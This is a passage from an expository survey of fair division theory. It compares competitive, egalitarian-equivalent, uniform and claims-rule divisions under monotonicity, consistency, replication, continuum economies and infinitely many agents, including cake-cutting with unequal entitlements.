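All the entries except the last follow Moulin, who lists the fixed-reference rule as inconsistent. However, the rule is consistent if more of any good always makes an agent better off. When some agents leave with their bundles, the others' bundles are still an efficient division of what remains, and each remaining agent still finds their bundle as good as the same multiple of the reference bundle. A higher multiple would make them all better off, which is impossible because their division is already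 efficient. A lower multiple would be inefficient because it would make them all worse off than their current bundles do.

To compare the rules, suppose agents 3 and 4 leave with all the Y, so agents 1 and 2 have four units of X between them.

- The competitive rule again gives each of them two units. In general the old prices still work, because the remaining agents' bundles all cost the same.
- The first egalitarian-equivalent rule now uses a fraction of the four units of X as its reference bundle. Each agent therefore gets two units instead of 1.6 and 2.4, so the rule is inconsistent.
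- If the fixed reference bundle is one unit of each good, the second rule still gives 1.6 and 2.4. But agent 1 now receives less than half of the only good, which violates the lower bound.

These rules are closely related to the bargaining solutions when each agent's utility doubles as their bundle doubles, as it does here. The competitive rule maximizes the product of utilities, like the Nash solution. The first egalitarian-equivalent rule gives everyone the same fraction of the utility they would get from the whole endowment, like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Thomson characterized by population monotonicity. The second is the egalitarian solution, with each agent's utility scaled so that the fixed bundle has a utility of 1.

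### When more goods make somebody worse off

In *Can everyone benefit from growth?*, Moulin and Thomson (1988) proved that no rule satisfies efficiency, resource monotonicity and the equal-division lower bound together. They also proved that no efficient and resource monotonic rule can ensure that no agent receives more of every good than another agent. No-envy is a stronger requirement, so such a rule cannot satisfy no-envy either.

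An example with two agents, A and B, and two goods, X and Y, proves the first theorem. Each agent makes a dish from both goods. One portion of A's dish takes one unit of X and two of Y, and one portion of B's takes two of X and one of Y. Neither agent has any use for extra units of one good without the other.

- If they own three units of X and six of Y, an equal share lets A make 1½ portions and B make ¾. This uses all the X, so neither can have more without leaving the other below the lower bound. A rule that meets the bound must choose exactly these amounts.
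- If they own six units of X and three of Y, the same reasoning gives A ¾ of a portion and B 1½.
- If they own three units of each, resource monotonicity allows neither agent more than ¾ of a portion. Otherwise A would lose when three units of X arrived, or B would lose when three units of Y arrived. But three units of each are enough for one portion each, so the division is inefficient.

The table shows how many portions A and B make under each rule.

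| Rule | 3 X and 3 Y | 3 X and 6 Y | 6 X and 3 Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | ¾, ¾ | 1½, ¾ | ¾, 1½ |
| Competitive | 1, 1 | 1½, ¾ | ¾, 1½ |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, reference from the endowment | 1, 1 | 1½, ¾ | ¾, 1½ |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, fixed reference of one X and one Y | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Under the competitive rule, three extra units of Y make Y free. A then spends the whole budget on X, which leaves less X for B and makes B worse off than without the extra Y. The fixed-reference rule protects B, but it gives A half a portion less than A could make from an equal share of everything. Moulin sets this rule aside because it fails both fairness tests and the choice of reference bundle is arbitrary.

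Thomson reports that the impossibility remains even if the lower bound is weakened so that each agent must only be as well off as with a fixed percentage of the endowment, however small. The example can be adapted to a guarantee of 1%. Suppose A needs one unit of X and 100 of Y to make a portion, B needs 100 of X and one of Y, and they own 101 units of each good. They can make one portion each. If Y increases to 10,100 units, A must make at least 1.01 portions, the number 1% of the endowment allows. That leaves at most 99.99 units of X, so B makes at most 0.9999 portions. If X increases instead, the same limit applies to A. Under resource monotonicity, both must therefore make less than one portion in the original problem, which is inefficient.

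The contradiction depends on the two goods being strong complements, which each agent needs in nearly fixed proportions. Thomson notes that the competitive rule is resource monotonic and population monotonic if goods are close enough substitutes and richer agents buy more of every good.

### When another agent arrives

The competitive rule can also violate population monotonicity. Suppose A and B share three units of X and six of Y. At first Y is free, and A makes 1½ portions while B makes ¾. Then C arrives and wants only Y. Y is no longer free, and its competitive price now equals that of X. C buys three units of Y, and A and B make one portion each. B therefore gains from C's arrival, even though the same goods must serve three people instead of two.

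Under the first egalitarian-equivalent rule, C's arrival reduces the reference bundle from ½ of the endowment to 4/9. A's portions fall to 1⅓ and B's to ⅔, so both contribute to C's share. The rule is population monotonic because a new agent leaves the endowment unchanged and can only reduce the fraction of it in the reference bundle.

Unlike resource monotonicity, population monotonicity is compatible with efficiency and the lower bound together. However, it is incompatible with efficiency and no-envy together. Thomson attributes the incompatibility theorem to Kim (2004) and notes that the proof needs at least eight agents.

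Consistency favours the competitive rule. Thomson states a theorem that, if indifference curves have no kinks, any rule that satisfies consistency, efficiency, the lower bound and replication invariance must choose competitive divisions. Replication invariance means that duplicating every agent and the endowment duplicates the division. Someone who accepts these four axioms must therefore give up both monotonicity axioms, at least where goods are strong complements. Thomson and Zhou proved a related theorem for a continuum of agents.

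### One good that people can have too much of

The conflict eases when there is only one good and people want a limited amount of it. In the standard model, which Yves Sprumont introduced in 1991, each agent has a preferred amount, or peak, and likes an award less the further it moves from the peak in either direction. For example, suppose three colleagues share a task that they enjoy up to a point, with peaks of one, three and five hours. Together they must work all the available hours. If there are fewer than nine hours, the sum of the peaks, efficiency requires that nobody work more than their peak, and if there are more than nine, that nobody work less.

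When hours are scarce, the uniform rule is CEA with peaks in place of claims. With peaks of 1, 3 and 5, it divides six hours into 1, 2½ and 2½. When there are too many hours, everyone works the same number except those who want more, who work their peak, so twelve hours are divided into 3½, 3½ and 5. Dividing six hours in proportion to the peaks would give ⅔, 2 and 3⅓, and the second colleague, whose peak is 3, might well envy the third. Moulin points out that the proportional rule has no special standing here because a peak, unlike a claim, is a taste and not a right.

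Resource monotonicity needs a new form, since extra hours may make a colleague worse off. When the hours rise from six to twelve, the first colleague moves away from a peak of one and the third reaches a peak of five. This violates the requirement that a change in the hours never help one colleague and hurt another. Thomson reports that every rule satisfying no-envy or the lower bound violates this requirement, even if the rule is inefficient. A one-sided version applies only when hours are scarce both before and after the change, or excessive both before and after. The uniform rule satisfies this version, the corresponding version of population monotonicity, consistency, no-envy and the lower bound.

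Several theorems characterize the uniform rule. Thomson shows that it is the only efficient and envy-free rule that depends on nothing but the peaks. The proof is short when hours are scarce. Suppose an agent receives less than their peak and less than somebody else. The agent could have the same peak but prefer the other person's award to their own. The rule would still give the same awards, so the agent would envy the other person. Hence everyone below their peak must receive at least as much as anyone else, which is the uniform division.

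The uniform rule is also the only consistent rule that is efficient and envy-free and always selects a single division. According to Moulin, it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, equal treatment and strategy-proofness, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with six hours, the second colleague wants three hours and gets 2½. Reporting a higher peak would change nothing, and reporting one below 2½ would only reduce the award. Thomson (2014) surveys this literature and concludes that the uniform rule is the best behaved from a variety of viewpoints.

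### Additive utilities

Excluding complementary goods also eases the conflict. With additive utilities, the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. Websites such as Spliddit use additive utilities when they have heirs or divorcing partners distribute points among objects. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, defend the competitive rule for such problems, partly because it is resource monotonic when utilities are additive.

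When two agents share a good under the competitive rule, the ratio of their utilities equals the ratio of the points they assigned to that good. Agents connected through shared goods therefore gain or lose together, and as the endowment grows they all gain because they have more to share. An agent who shares nothing gets more of the goods they already have. Which goods each agent consumes can change as the endowment grows, but utilities change continuously, so nobody loses when this happens either.

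Consistency and resource monotonicity together imply population monotonicity. If an agent leaves with their bundle, consistency implies that nobody else's award changes. If the agent instead leaves the bundle behind, the others have more to divide, and resource monotonicity implies that none of them is worse off.

The first egalitarian-equivalent rule is not resource monotonic even with additive utilities. In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's example, three agents assign these points to four goods:

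| Agent | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Before d arrives, everyone gets their favourite good and 60% of their points. Only agents 2 and 3 want d, and the competitive rule splits it between them. Each gains two points but now has 5 of 9, or about 56%, while agent 1 stays at 60%. The egalitarian-equivalent rule must equalize the percentages, so it takes 4/59 of good a from agent 1 and gives it to the other two, which leaves agent 1 worse off than before d arrived.

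The two rules also create different incentives. Suppose one agent assigns 6, 3 and 1 points to three goods, and another assigns 1, 3 and 6. Both rules give each agent their favourite and split the middle good equally. If the first agent falsely raises the last bid from 1 to 3, the egalitarian-equivalent rule gives that agent 8/11 of the middle good instead of half. The competitive division does not change, because it satisfies independence of lost bids, which means that changing an agent's bid on a good has no effect if the agent receives none of it before or after the change. Agents can still gain under the competitive rule by misreporting their bids on goods they do receive. For general preferences, egalitarian equivalence has a more severe incentive problem, summarized in the title of Hayashi (2023), *Egalitarian equivalence and implementability imply equal division*.

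Bogomolnaia and Moulin use independence of lost bids to characterize the competitive rule. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) shortens the list of axioms to efficiency, independence of lost bids, a unique list of utilities, and either equal treatment or the lower bound. To see why, take a competitive division and suppose first that every agent values every good at its price. The agents then have identical preferences and bundles of equal value, so equal treatment allows this division. Now restore the true preferences, scaled so that each agent's bundle keeps the same total value. This only lowers bids on goods that an agent does not receive, so the rule must still allow the same division.

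The strongest case against the competitive rule is that it can fail to reward flexible agents. Suppose three agents each want only one of three goods, a different one for each, and a fourth likes all three equally. The competitive rule gives each of the first three ¾ of their good and the fourth ¼ of every good, which is no better than an equal share. The egalitarian-equivalent rule gives everyone half of what they want. Bogomolnaia and Moulin concede the point about flexibility, but object that the egalitarian-equivalent rule gives the fourth agent twice an equal share of every good. The first three agents could also get ¾ each without the fourth, by pooling their equal shares and trading among themselves.

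The competitive rule loses most of its advantages when people divide chores. Suppose agent 1 finds chore b three times as unpleasant as chore a, agent 2 finds a three times as unpleasant as b, and agent 3 dislikes both equally. Everyone must earn the same income by doing chores. In one competitive division, agents 1 and 2 each do ⅔ of the chore they dislike less, and agent 3 does the rest. In another, agents 1 and 3 split a, and agent 2 does all of b. In a third, agents 2 and 3 split b, and agent 1 does all of a. With more agents and chores, the number of competitive divisions can grow exponentially.

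Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no efficient rule for at least three agents and two chores satisfies both resource monotonicity and the lower bound. With at least four agents and two chores, no rule that selects a unique list of utilities is efficient, envy-free and continuous. The egalitarian-equivalent rule is still continuous, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues recommend it for chores. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) covers mixtures of goods and chores. It shows that if some division makes everyone better off than they would be with nothing to divide, the competitive utilities are unique and maximize the product of utilities.

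## What happens when each agent becomes negligible?

With two or three agents, one person's claim or taste can change everyone's share. In a bankruptcy with ten thousand small creditors, no single creditor has much effect on the others' shares. Economists model such populations in two ways. One is replication, which copies a finite problem repeatedly so that each agent becomes a smaller part of the whole. The other replaces the list of agents with a continuum, such as the points between 0 and 1. A group's weight is then the length it occupies, and integrals replace sums. Such an economy is called atomless because no single agent has any weight.

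### Copying a claims problem

The *k*-replica of a claims problem has *k* copies of each agent, all with that agent's claim, and *k* times the endowment. The 2-replica of the running example has six agents, two with each of the claims 100, 200 and 300, and an endowment of 400. A rule is replication invariant if every copy of an agent receives what that agent received in the original problem.

Every parametric rule has this property. If the awards *f*(*cᵢ*, λ) add up to *E* in the original problem, then *k* copies of them add up to *kE* at the same λ. CEA therefore gives everyone 66⅔ and CEL gives 0, 50 and 150, however many copies there are. By Young's theorem, every rule that satisfies continuity, consistency and equal treatment of equals is parametric, and so has this property.

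Replication invariance differs from scale invariance because it multiplies the number of people and leaves each person's claim unchanged. A rule that guarantees a minimum of 30 before dividing proportionally is not scale invariant, but it is parametric and therefore replication invariant.

Sequential priority fails the axiom because it cannot treat copies alike. If the agents with claims of 100 come first, half of those with claims of 200 receive their full claims and the other half get nothing. Random arrival also fails, but it satisfies equal treatment. All copies of an agent therefore receive the same award, and we can follow that award as the population grows.

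### Two rules that change with the population

Chun and Thomson (2004), in *Convergence under Replication of Rules to Adjudicate Conflicting Claims*, proved that under replication the random arrival rule approaches the proportional rule and the minimal overlap rule approaches the constrained equal losses (CEL) rule.

Some problems leave no room for convergence. With claims of 100 and 200 and an endowment of 150, random arrival gives 50 and 100, which is already proportional, and it gives the same awards after any number of copies. This follows from self-duality, because the endowment is half the total claims. The estate of 200 in the running example shows more:

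| Agents with each claim | Random arrival | Minimal overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 33.3, 83.3, 83.3 |
| 2 | 36.7, 66.7, 96.7 | 16.7, 41.7, 141.7 |
| 4 | 34.2, 67.3, 98.5 | 8.3, 45.8, 145.8 |
| Limit | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 0, 50, 150 |

The two rules agree on the original problem and then move apart.

Random arrival becomes proportional because of the law of large numbers. The endowment is a third of the total claims. In a large crowd, the first third of the people to arrive will hold close to a third of the claims, so the money runs out at about that point. People who arrive earlier are paid in full and people who arrive later get nothing, except for one person who may be paid in part. Each agent therefore has about a one-in-three chance of full payment, whatever the size of the claim, and the average award is about a third of the claim. The awards are proportional only on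 average, and if a bank actually paid people in order of arrival, about two-thirds of them would still get nothing.

The minimal overlap rule arranges the claims so that as many units of the endowment as possible have exactly one claimant, then as many as possible have exactly two, and so on. The claimants of each unit share it equally. If no claim is as large as the endowment, the arrangement depends on a threshold *t*. The part of each claim above *t* covers units that nobody else claims, and the parts below *t* all overlap on the same *t* units.

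With two copies of the running example, *t* is 200. Each agent with a claim of 300 gets 100 uncontested units. All six agents share the first hundred of the other 200 units equally, and the four with the larger claims share the second hundred equally. Each agent with a claim of 300 therefore gets 100 + 16⅔ + 25 = 141⅔ units.

The uncontested parts have the form max{*cᵢ* − *t*, 0}, which is the formula for CEL. The two rules differ only in the contested units, which never number more than the largest claim. As the population grows, more people share these units, and each person's share of them shrinks to zero.

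A third rule, which repeatedly applies the reasonable lower bound, also becomes proportional. This bound guarantees each of *n* agents 1/*n* of their claim or of the endowment, whichever is smaller. The rule pays these amounts, subtracts them from the claims and the endowment, and starts again. In the running example it gives 44.4, 77.8 and 77.8. Thomson's 2014 survey reports a theorem of Dominguez and Thomson (2006) that under replication these awards converge to the proportional ones. Once replication has made the endowment larger than every claim, each round pays all agents the same fraction of what they are still owed. This stops only when the remaining endowment is smaller than someone's remaining claim, and in a large population that remainder is a negligible share of the original endowment.

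### Populations that are not copies

*On the convergence of the random arrival rule in large claims problems* (Chun and Lee, 2007) lets new agents have different claims from the old ones, because real populations don't grow by exact copying. It even lets one agent's claim change or grow without limit as the population grows. Under two conditions, the random arrival rule still approaches the proportional rule.

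- The endowment must not become negligible compared with the total claims.
- No claim may be too large compared with the other positive claims. To state this exactly, line up the agents from the smallest claim to the largest, and count how many neighbours in the line have claims that together fit inside the largest one. That number must become a negligible fraction of the population.

Convergence here means that the difference between the two awards tends to zero, either in absolute terms or, where awards grow without limit, as a fraction of the claim.

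The second condition excludes cases like the following. A thousand people claim 1 each, one firm claims 1,000, and the endowment is 500. The proportional rule gives the firm 250 and each person 0.25. Under random arrival, the firm gets whatever is left when it arrives, which is nothing if at least 500 people came first. On average it gets about 125 and each person gets about 0.375. Adding more people doesn't bring the two rules closer together if the firm's claim grows in step with their number, because the number of small claims that fit inside the firm's claim then nearly equals the population.

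If the endowment stayed at 100 while the number of agents with claims of 100 and 200 grew, whoever arrived first would always take everything. Agents with either claim would therefore receive the same award on average, whereas the proportional rule would give the larger claimants twice as much. Average awards under both rules would tend to zero, and so would the difference between them, but the ratio of the larger claimants' average award to the smaller claimants' would stay at 1 instead of 2.

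### Consistency in an atomless economy

With several goods, the competitive rule assumes that everyone takes prices as given. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, questions this assumption for finite economies, where each agent nearly always has some influence over prices. A continuum removes that influence and also makes it easier to derive the competitive rule from axioms that don't mention prices.

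*Consistent Solutions in Atomless Economies* (Zhou and Thomson, 1993) proves that in an atomless economy, any efficient, equitable and consistent solution must select allocations supported by equal-budget competitive equilibria with slack. Equitable here means meeting the equal-division lower bound. Because a solution, unlike a rule, may select more than one allocation, consistency requires only that the solution still allow the remaining agents to keep their bundles.

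The slack is necessary because the theorem allows people to have enough of everything. If everybody always wants more, no slack is needed. The three colleagues, for example, want to work 1, 3 and 5 hours but have only 6 hours to share. If each had a budget of 2 hours, the first would use only 1, leaving an hour unused. The slack is a supplement to the budget, which must be the same for everyone. Here a supplement of half an hour raises each budget to 2½, and the colleagues then choose 1, 2½ and 2½, which is the uniform division. Murakami and Urai credit the idea to Aumann and Drèze (1986) and note that it is also called dividend equilibrium.

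The argument is easiest to follow in that case if indifference curves also have no kinks and everyone receives some of every good. Efficiency then implies that all agents would trade small amounts at the same rates, and these rates define prices. The remaining step is to show that everyone's bundle costs the same at these prices.

Suppose instead that some bundles are cheaper than others. In a continuum, nearly every agent with a cheap bundle belongs to a group of positive weight whose members have almost the same tastes and almost the same bundle. Suppose everyone leaves except this group and a few agents with expensive bundles. By consistency, those who remain may keep their bundles, so the lower bound must hold among them. An equal share of what they hold is the cheap bundle moved slightly towards an expensive one, so it costs a little more at the common prices. Because indifference curves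 have no kinks, an agent in the group prefers the equal share if the move is small enough, which contradicts the lower bound.

### Why the argument fails with two agents

The move towards the expensive bundle has to be small, but a finite economy may not contain a group that produces a small move. Suppose A and B jointly own 30 units of X and 30 of Y. A's utility from *x* units of X and *y* units of Y is the cube root of *x*²*y*, and B's is the cube root of *xy*², so 10 units of each good give either of them a utility of 10. The competitive rule gives A 20 units of X and 10 of Y, and gives B 10 units of X and 20 of Y.

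Suppose A gets only 19.5 units of X and about 9.5 of Y, and B gets the rest. This division is efficient and gives A a utility of 15.35, more than the 15 from an equal share. B does better still. But A's bundle costs about 7% less than B's. Consistency can't exclude this division, because if either agent leaves, the other has nobody to share with.

Three copies of the economy are enough to exclude this division, because two of the B's can leave, and three A's and one B remain. An equal share of their combined bundles gives A a utility of 15.39, which is more than A gets from its own bundle. With two A's and one B, the equal share contains more of B's mixture and gives A only 15.31, so A still prefers its own bundle. More copies exclude smaller differences in budgets, and a continuum of agents excludes all differences.

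This explains why the finite version of the theorem needs replication invariance as an additional axiom. Without it, a solution could select competitive allocations in large economies and something else in small ones. *Consistent Solutions in Exchange Economies* (Dagan, 1995) uses the same axioms to obtain equal budgets with slack, without assuming a continuum of agents. The result requires smooth preferences but not convex ones, so people may dislike mixtures of goods.

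Zhou, in *Strictly Fair Allocations in Large Exchange Economies*, calls an allocation strictly fair if nobody prefers the average bundle of any group to their own. Zhou shows that, with differentiable utilities, the strictly fair allocations in a large economy coincide with the equal-income competitive ones, both for growing finite economies and for the continuum.

The ordinary no-envy test compares people only one at a time, so adding copies of each person doesn't strengthen it. Neither A nor B envies the other in the division with unequal budgets, and that remains true with a million copies of each. A variety of tastes does help. As Thomson recounts in *Fair Allocation Rules*, Varian (1976) showed that in a continuum of agents whose tastes vary continuously, an efficient and envy-free allocation is competitive with equal incomes if bundles vary smoothly from one agent to the next. If budgets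 rose along the continuum, someone would envy a neighbour with nearly the same tastes and slightly more to spend, but even a very large population can lack such neighbours.

### What large numbers leave open

Large populations therefore narrow the choice of rules in both models, but the axioms still need a separate justification. In claims problems, some inconsistent rules get closer to the proportional rule or CEL as the population grows, but this gives no reason to choose between those two, or to prefer either to CEA or the Talmud rule. In economies with several goods, consistency becomes much more demanding.

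A different axiom can lead to a rule other than the competitive one. Sprumont and Zhou (1999) required that when some people's preferences change and others arrive or leave, everyone else gain together or lose together. Thomson reports a version of their theorem for a continuum of agents, in which the only rule that satisfies this solidarity requirement, efficiency and the lower bound is the egalitarian-equivalent rule whose reference bundle is a fraction of the endowment. Moulin proved that no-envy, efficiency and population monotonicity still conflict in a continuum of agents with diverse tastes.

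Many large populations include a few large agents, such as a bank among thousands of small creditors. Zhou extended the analysis to economies that combine such agents with an atomless group, but obtained the competitive conclusion only for members of that group. The axioms don't determine how to treat the large agents, whose shares may matter most to everyone else.

Theorems about a continuum of agents allow exceptions for any set of agents whose total weight is zero, and a single agent has no weight. An allocation could therefore leave one person with nothing and still count as strictly fair. In a finite population of any size, leaving one person with nothing would violate the equal-division lower bound.

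## Can a fixed amount be divided among infinitely many agents?

A continuum of agents can share an endowment equally because no single agent has any weight. If there are instead infinitely many agents numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each counts as a whole person, then each award is an ordinary amount. Balance then requires the infinite sum of the awards to equal the endowment.

A fixed amount cannot be fully divided into equal shares among infinitely many agents. Suppose everyone gets the same amount *s* from an endowment of 1. If *s* is positive, however small, any group of more than 1/*s* agents receives more than 1 in total. If *s* is zero, none of the endowment is distributed. So when all claims are equal, no rule satisfies both equal treatment and balance. Requiring only feasibility instead of balance doesn't help much, because the only feasible equal division gives everyone nothing.

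The same arithmetic limits unequal divisions. At most a hundred agents can receive 1/100 or more of the endowment, and at most a million can receive a millionth or more. A balanced rule must therefore favour some agents over others with the same claim. For example, if everyone claims 1 and the endowment is 3, sequential priority gives the first three agents 1 each and the rest nothing.

One could try to avoid this problem by changing how awards add up. For example, a group's share could equal its long-run frequency in the list, so that the even-numbered agents together hold half of the endowment and the agents numbered 100, 200, 300 and so on together hold 1%. This treats the agents alike and gives the whole population the entire endowment, but each agent holds zero and so has nothing to spend.

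### Claims with a finite total

The definitions for claims problems extend easily to an infinite list of agents if the claims are summable, meaning that their total *C* is finite. Suppose the claims are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and the endowment is 1/2. The proportional rule halves every claim. Under CEA, λ is 1/8, so the first three agents get 1/8 each and the others get their full claims, which also add up to 1/8. CEL reduces the first two claims by 1/8 each and gives the other agents nothing.

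The table compares this problem with two in which the total claims are infinite. "None" means that the rule has no balanced division.

| Rule | Claims 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …; endowment 1/2 | Claims 1, 1/2, 1/3, …; endowment 1 | Claims 1, 1, 1, …; endowment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, … | none | none |
| CEA | 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16, … | none | none |
| CEL | 3/8, 1/8, 0, 0, … | 13/18, 4/18, 1/18, 0, … | none |
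| Talmud | 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, … | none | none |
| Random arrival | 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, … | none | none |
| Sequential priority | 1/2, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, 0, … |

Every parametric rule, including the first four in the table, works for summable claims. Such a rule gives agent *i* the award *f*(*cᵢ*, λ), which rises continuously from zero to the full claim as λ rises. With infinitely many agents, the proof must show that some λ makes the awards sum to *E*.

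The awards of the first *n* agents add up to a continuous function of λ, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The remaining agents' awards add up to at most the total of their claims, whatever λ is, and a large enough *n* makes that total as small as we like. The full sum is therefore continuous, which is a simple case of the dominated convergence theorem. The sum is zero at the lowest λ and *C* at the highest, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals *E* for some λ. As with finite groups, every λ that gives this total gives the same awards.

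The extended rule is also consistent, by the same argument as before, even if infinitely many agents leave at once.

Conversely, suppose a consistent rule covers infinite problems and is parametric for finite groups, as Young's theorem implies if the rule also satisfies continuity and equal treatment. If everyone except the first *n* agents leaves an infinite problem with their awards, consistency means that those who stay keep theirs, so some λ produces all *n* awards. The values of λ that do this form a closed interval, which shrinks or stays the same as *n* increases. These nested intervals have a point in common (counting the two ends of λ's range), and that λ produces everyone's award. The rule is therefore parametric for the infinite problem too.

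With infinitely many agents, continuity depends on what counts as a small change. Suppose one agent far down the list, agent *n*, claims an extra 1. Total claims rise from 1 to 2, so the proportional rule gives each agent a quarter of their claim instead of half, and agent 1's award falls from 1/4 to 1/8. As *n* grows, each particular agent's claim eventually stays at its original value, yet agent 1's award remains at 1/8. The proportional rule is therefore discontinuous if we compare claims one agent at a time. It is continuous if we measure a change by adding up the changes in all the claims. That sum is 1 here however large *n* is, so this example does not count as a small change.

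With summable claims, some rules work even though they have no first agent to serve. A priority rule that serves higher-numbered agents first gives agent *i* whatever is left after the later agents' full claims, up to agent *i*'s own claim. In the example, agents 2, 3, 4 and so on claim 1/2 between them, so they receive their full claims and agent 1 gets nothing. When everyone claims 1, the agents after any given agent claim an infinite total, so this rule gives nobody anything.

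Random arrival behaves similarly. We can put infinitely many agents in a random order by giving each an independent arrival time, chosen uniformly between noon and one o'clock. Nobody arrives first, because infinitely many agents arrive in every interval after noon, however short. If the claims are summable, the running total of claims still starts from zero and passes the endowment at some moment, so the awards are well defined and balanced. If the claims are not summable, with probability 1 that total is infinite at any moment after noon, and nobody gets anything.

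### Claims with an infinite total

The claims 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on tend to zero, but their sum is infinite. If the endowment is 1, CEL subtracts 5/18 from each of the first three agents' claims, which leaves them 13/18, 4/18 and 1/18. The fourth agent claims 1/4, which is less than 5/18, so that agent and all later ones get nothing.

CEL works because only finitely many claims exceed any positive μ, so the awards have a finite sum, and lowering μ towards zero makes that sum as large as necessary. The proportional rule fails because it gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. Any positive fraction of an infinite total is infinite, and a fraction of zero gives nothing. CEA fails because, for every positive λ, all agents far enough down the list get their full claims, which add up to infinity. The Talmud rule applies CEA to the half-claims when the endowment is below half of the total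 claims. This is always the case when the total is infinite, so the Talmud rule fails for the same reason as CEA.

CEL can fail too. When the claims are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on, it can divide at most three units, by setting μ at 1 and giving 2 units to the first agent and 1 to the second. To divide more, it would have to give the same positive amount to each of infinitely many agents.

No consistent rule can extend the proportional rule to these claims. If a consistent rule is proportional for two agents, any two awards must be in the ratio of the two agents' claims. Each award is then the same multiple of the agent's claim, so the total is again zero or infinite.

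So CEL exists where its dual, CEA, doesn't. Duality turns the problem of awarding *E* into the problem of sharing the loss, *C* − *E*. When *C* is infinite, the loss is infinite whether the endowment is 1 or 100, so it no longer distinguishes between the two problems. In the example, the losses under CEL are 5/18, 5/18, 5/18, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The CEA formula gives these losses when λ is 5/18, but every other positive λ also produces an infinite total, so the loss problem doesn't determine λ. A theorem about CEA therefore no longer automatically implies one about CEL.

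One could also apply a rule to the first *n* agents and let *n* grow. Every claim among the first *n* is at least 1/*n*, so CEA splits the endowment of 1 into equal awards of 1/*n*. The proportional rule gives agent 1 about 0.134 with a thousand agents and 0.069 with a million. Under both rules, the division is balanced for every *n*, but each agent's award tends to zero, so the limit wastes the whole endowment. Under CEL, agents after the third receive nothing and don't affect the other awards, so the limit is the division in the table.

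### A cake that people value differently

In a claims problem, everyone agrees on how much there is to divide. The literature on cake-cutting studies goods whose parts people value differently, such as a plot of land. Each person dividing the cake, called a guest, values the whole cake at 1, and the values of separate pieces add up, even for infinitely many pieces. No single point has any value, so a guest can cut any piece into two parts whose values to them are in any chosen ratio. Each guest has an entitlement *tᵢ*, and these add up to 1. A division is fair if every guest values their own piece at *tᵢ* or more.

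Differences in taste can remove the arithmetic obstacle. If each guest wants a different slice and nothing else, they can all have what they want. But a guarantee that covers every case must also cover guests with identical tastes. The values of those guests' shares add up to 1, so their entitlements cannot all be equal.

*The problem of fair division for countably many participants* (Legut, 1985) proves that a fair division exists for countably many participants and that a related cooperative game is totally balanced. In games with finitely many players, totally balanced means that every group can share its proceeds so that no smaller group within it could do better alone. *A game of fair division with continuum of players* (1987) considers a continuum of participants.

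*Cutting a Cake for Infinitely Many Guests* (Jankó and Joó, 2022) gives an elementary proof that a fair division exists for any positive entitlements that add up to 1. Familiar methods for finite groups fail when there are infinitely many guests. In the last-diminisher method, one guest cuts a slice, the others trim it in turn if they think it too large, and the last to trim it takes it. With infinitely many guests, the trimming may never stop, and nothing may be left of the slice. Methods that start with the smallest entitlement fail because there is no smallest entitlement.

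Their proof lets the guests in one at a time. At each stage it scales up the entitlements of those present so that they add up to 1, and the newcomer takes a share of every existing piece. If the entitlements are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the steps are simple:

- Guest 1 starts with the whole cake.
- When guest 2 arrives, the scaled entitlements are 2/3 and 1/3. Guest 1 cuts the cake into three parts of equal value, and guest 2 takes the one they like best.
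- When guest 3 arrives, the scaled entitlements are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Guests 1 and 2 each cut their piece into seven parts that they value equally, and guest 3 takes one part from each.

Guest 3 considers each chosen part worth at least a seventh of the piece it came from, and so gets at least a seventh of the whole cake. Guest 1 keeps 6/7 of 2/3, which is 4/7. As more guests arrive, the value of guest 1's piece falls from 1 to 2/3, then 4/7, then 8/15, and tends to 1/2. If the guests are entitled to other shares, the guest holding each piece and the newcomer divide it by a two-person method that allows unequal shares.

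The last step is to take the limit. Each guest's piece only shrinks, so we can define the final piece as the part the guest never gives up. Its value is the limit of the values of the guest's successive pieces, which is at least the guest's entitlement. The final pieces do not overlap, and anything left over can go to anyone.

This step requires values to add up over infinitely many pieces. *Counterexamples in the theory of fair division* (2009) describes a valuation that adds up only over finitely many. All the value of the interval from 0 to 1 lies in the rational numbers, but no single rational number has any value. We can list the rational numbers and remove them one by one. No single removal reduces the value, but what remains after all of them is worthless. Under such a valuation, a guest could keep their full entitlement at every stage and still finish with nothing of value.

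Jankó and Joó show that if at least two guests have different tastes, everybody can get more than their entitlement. Suppose guest 1 values the left side of the cake at 1/4 and the right side at 3/4, while guest 2 does the reverse. Guest 1 can then accept 35% of the left side and 55% of the right instead of 50% of each, and still has exactly 1/2. Guest 2 can accept 30% of the left and 10% of the right instead of 25% of each, and still has exactly 1/4. The shares of all the guests then add up to 90% on each side. If each side is divided separately with every share scaled up by a ninth, each of the infinitely many guests gets at least a ninth more than their entitlement.

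There is no comparable guarantee of no-envy. If the guests have identical tastes, avoiding envy requires all the pieces to have equal value, which is impossible.

The construction also never finishes, because guest 1 must give something up to every later guest. Even for a finite group, the number of steps may have no fixed limit. *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (Brandl and Mackenzie, 2025) gives the example of a will that divides land between a child and a grandchild so that the child's share equals the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's. The child's share is then irrational, about 61.8%. A mediator who learns the heirs' values by asking them to cut and appraise pieces can always finish in finitely many questions, but cannot promise a maximum number in advance. For a million people with equal entitlements, such a maximum exists even if the division must be free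 of envy.

### Eating a cake over time

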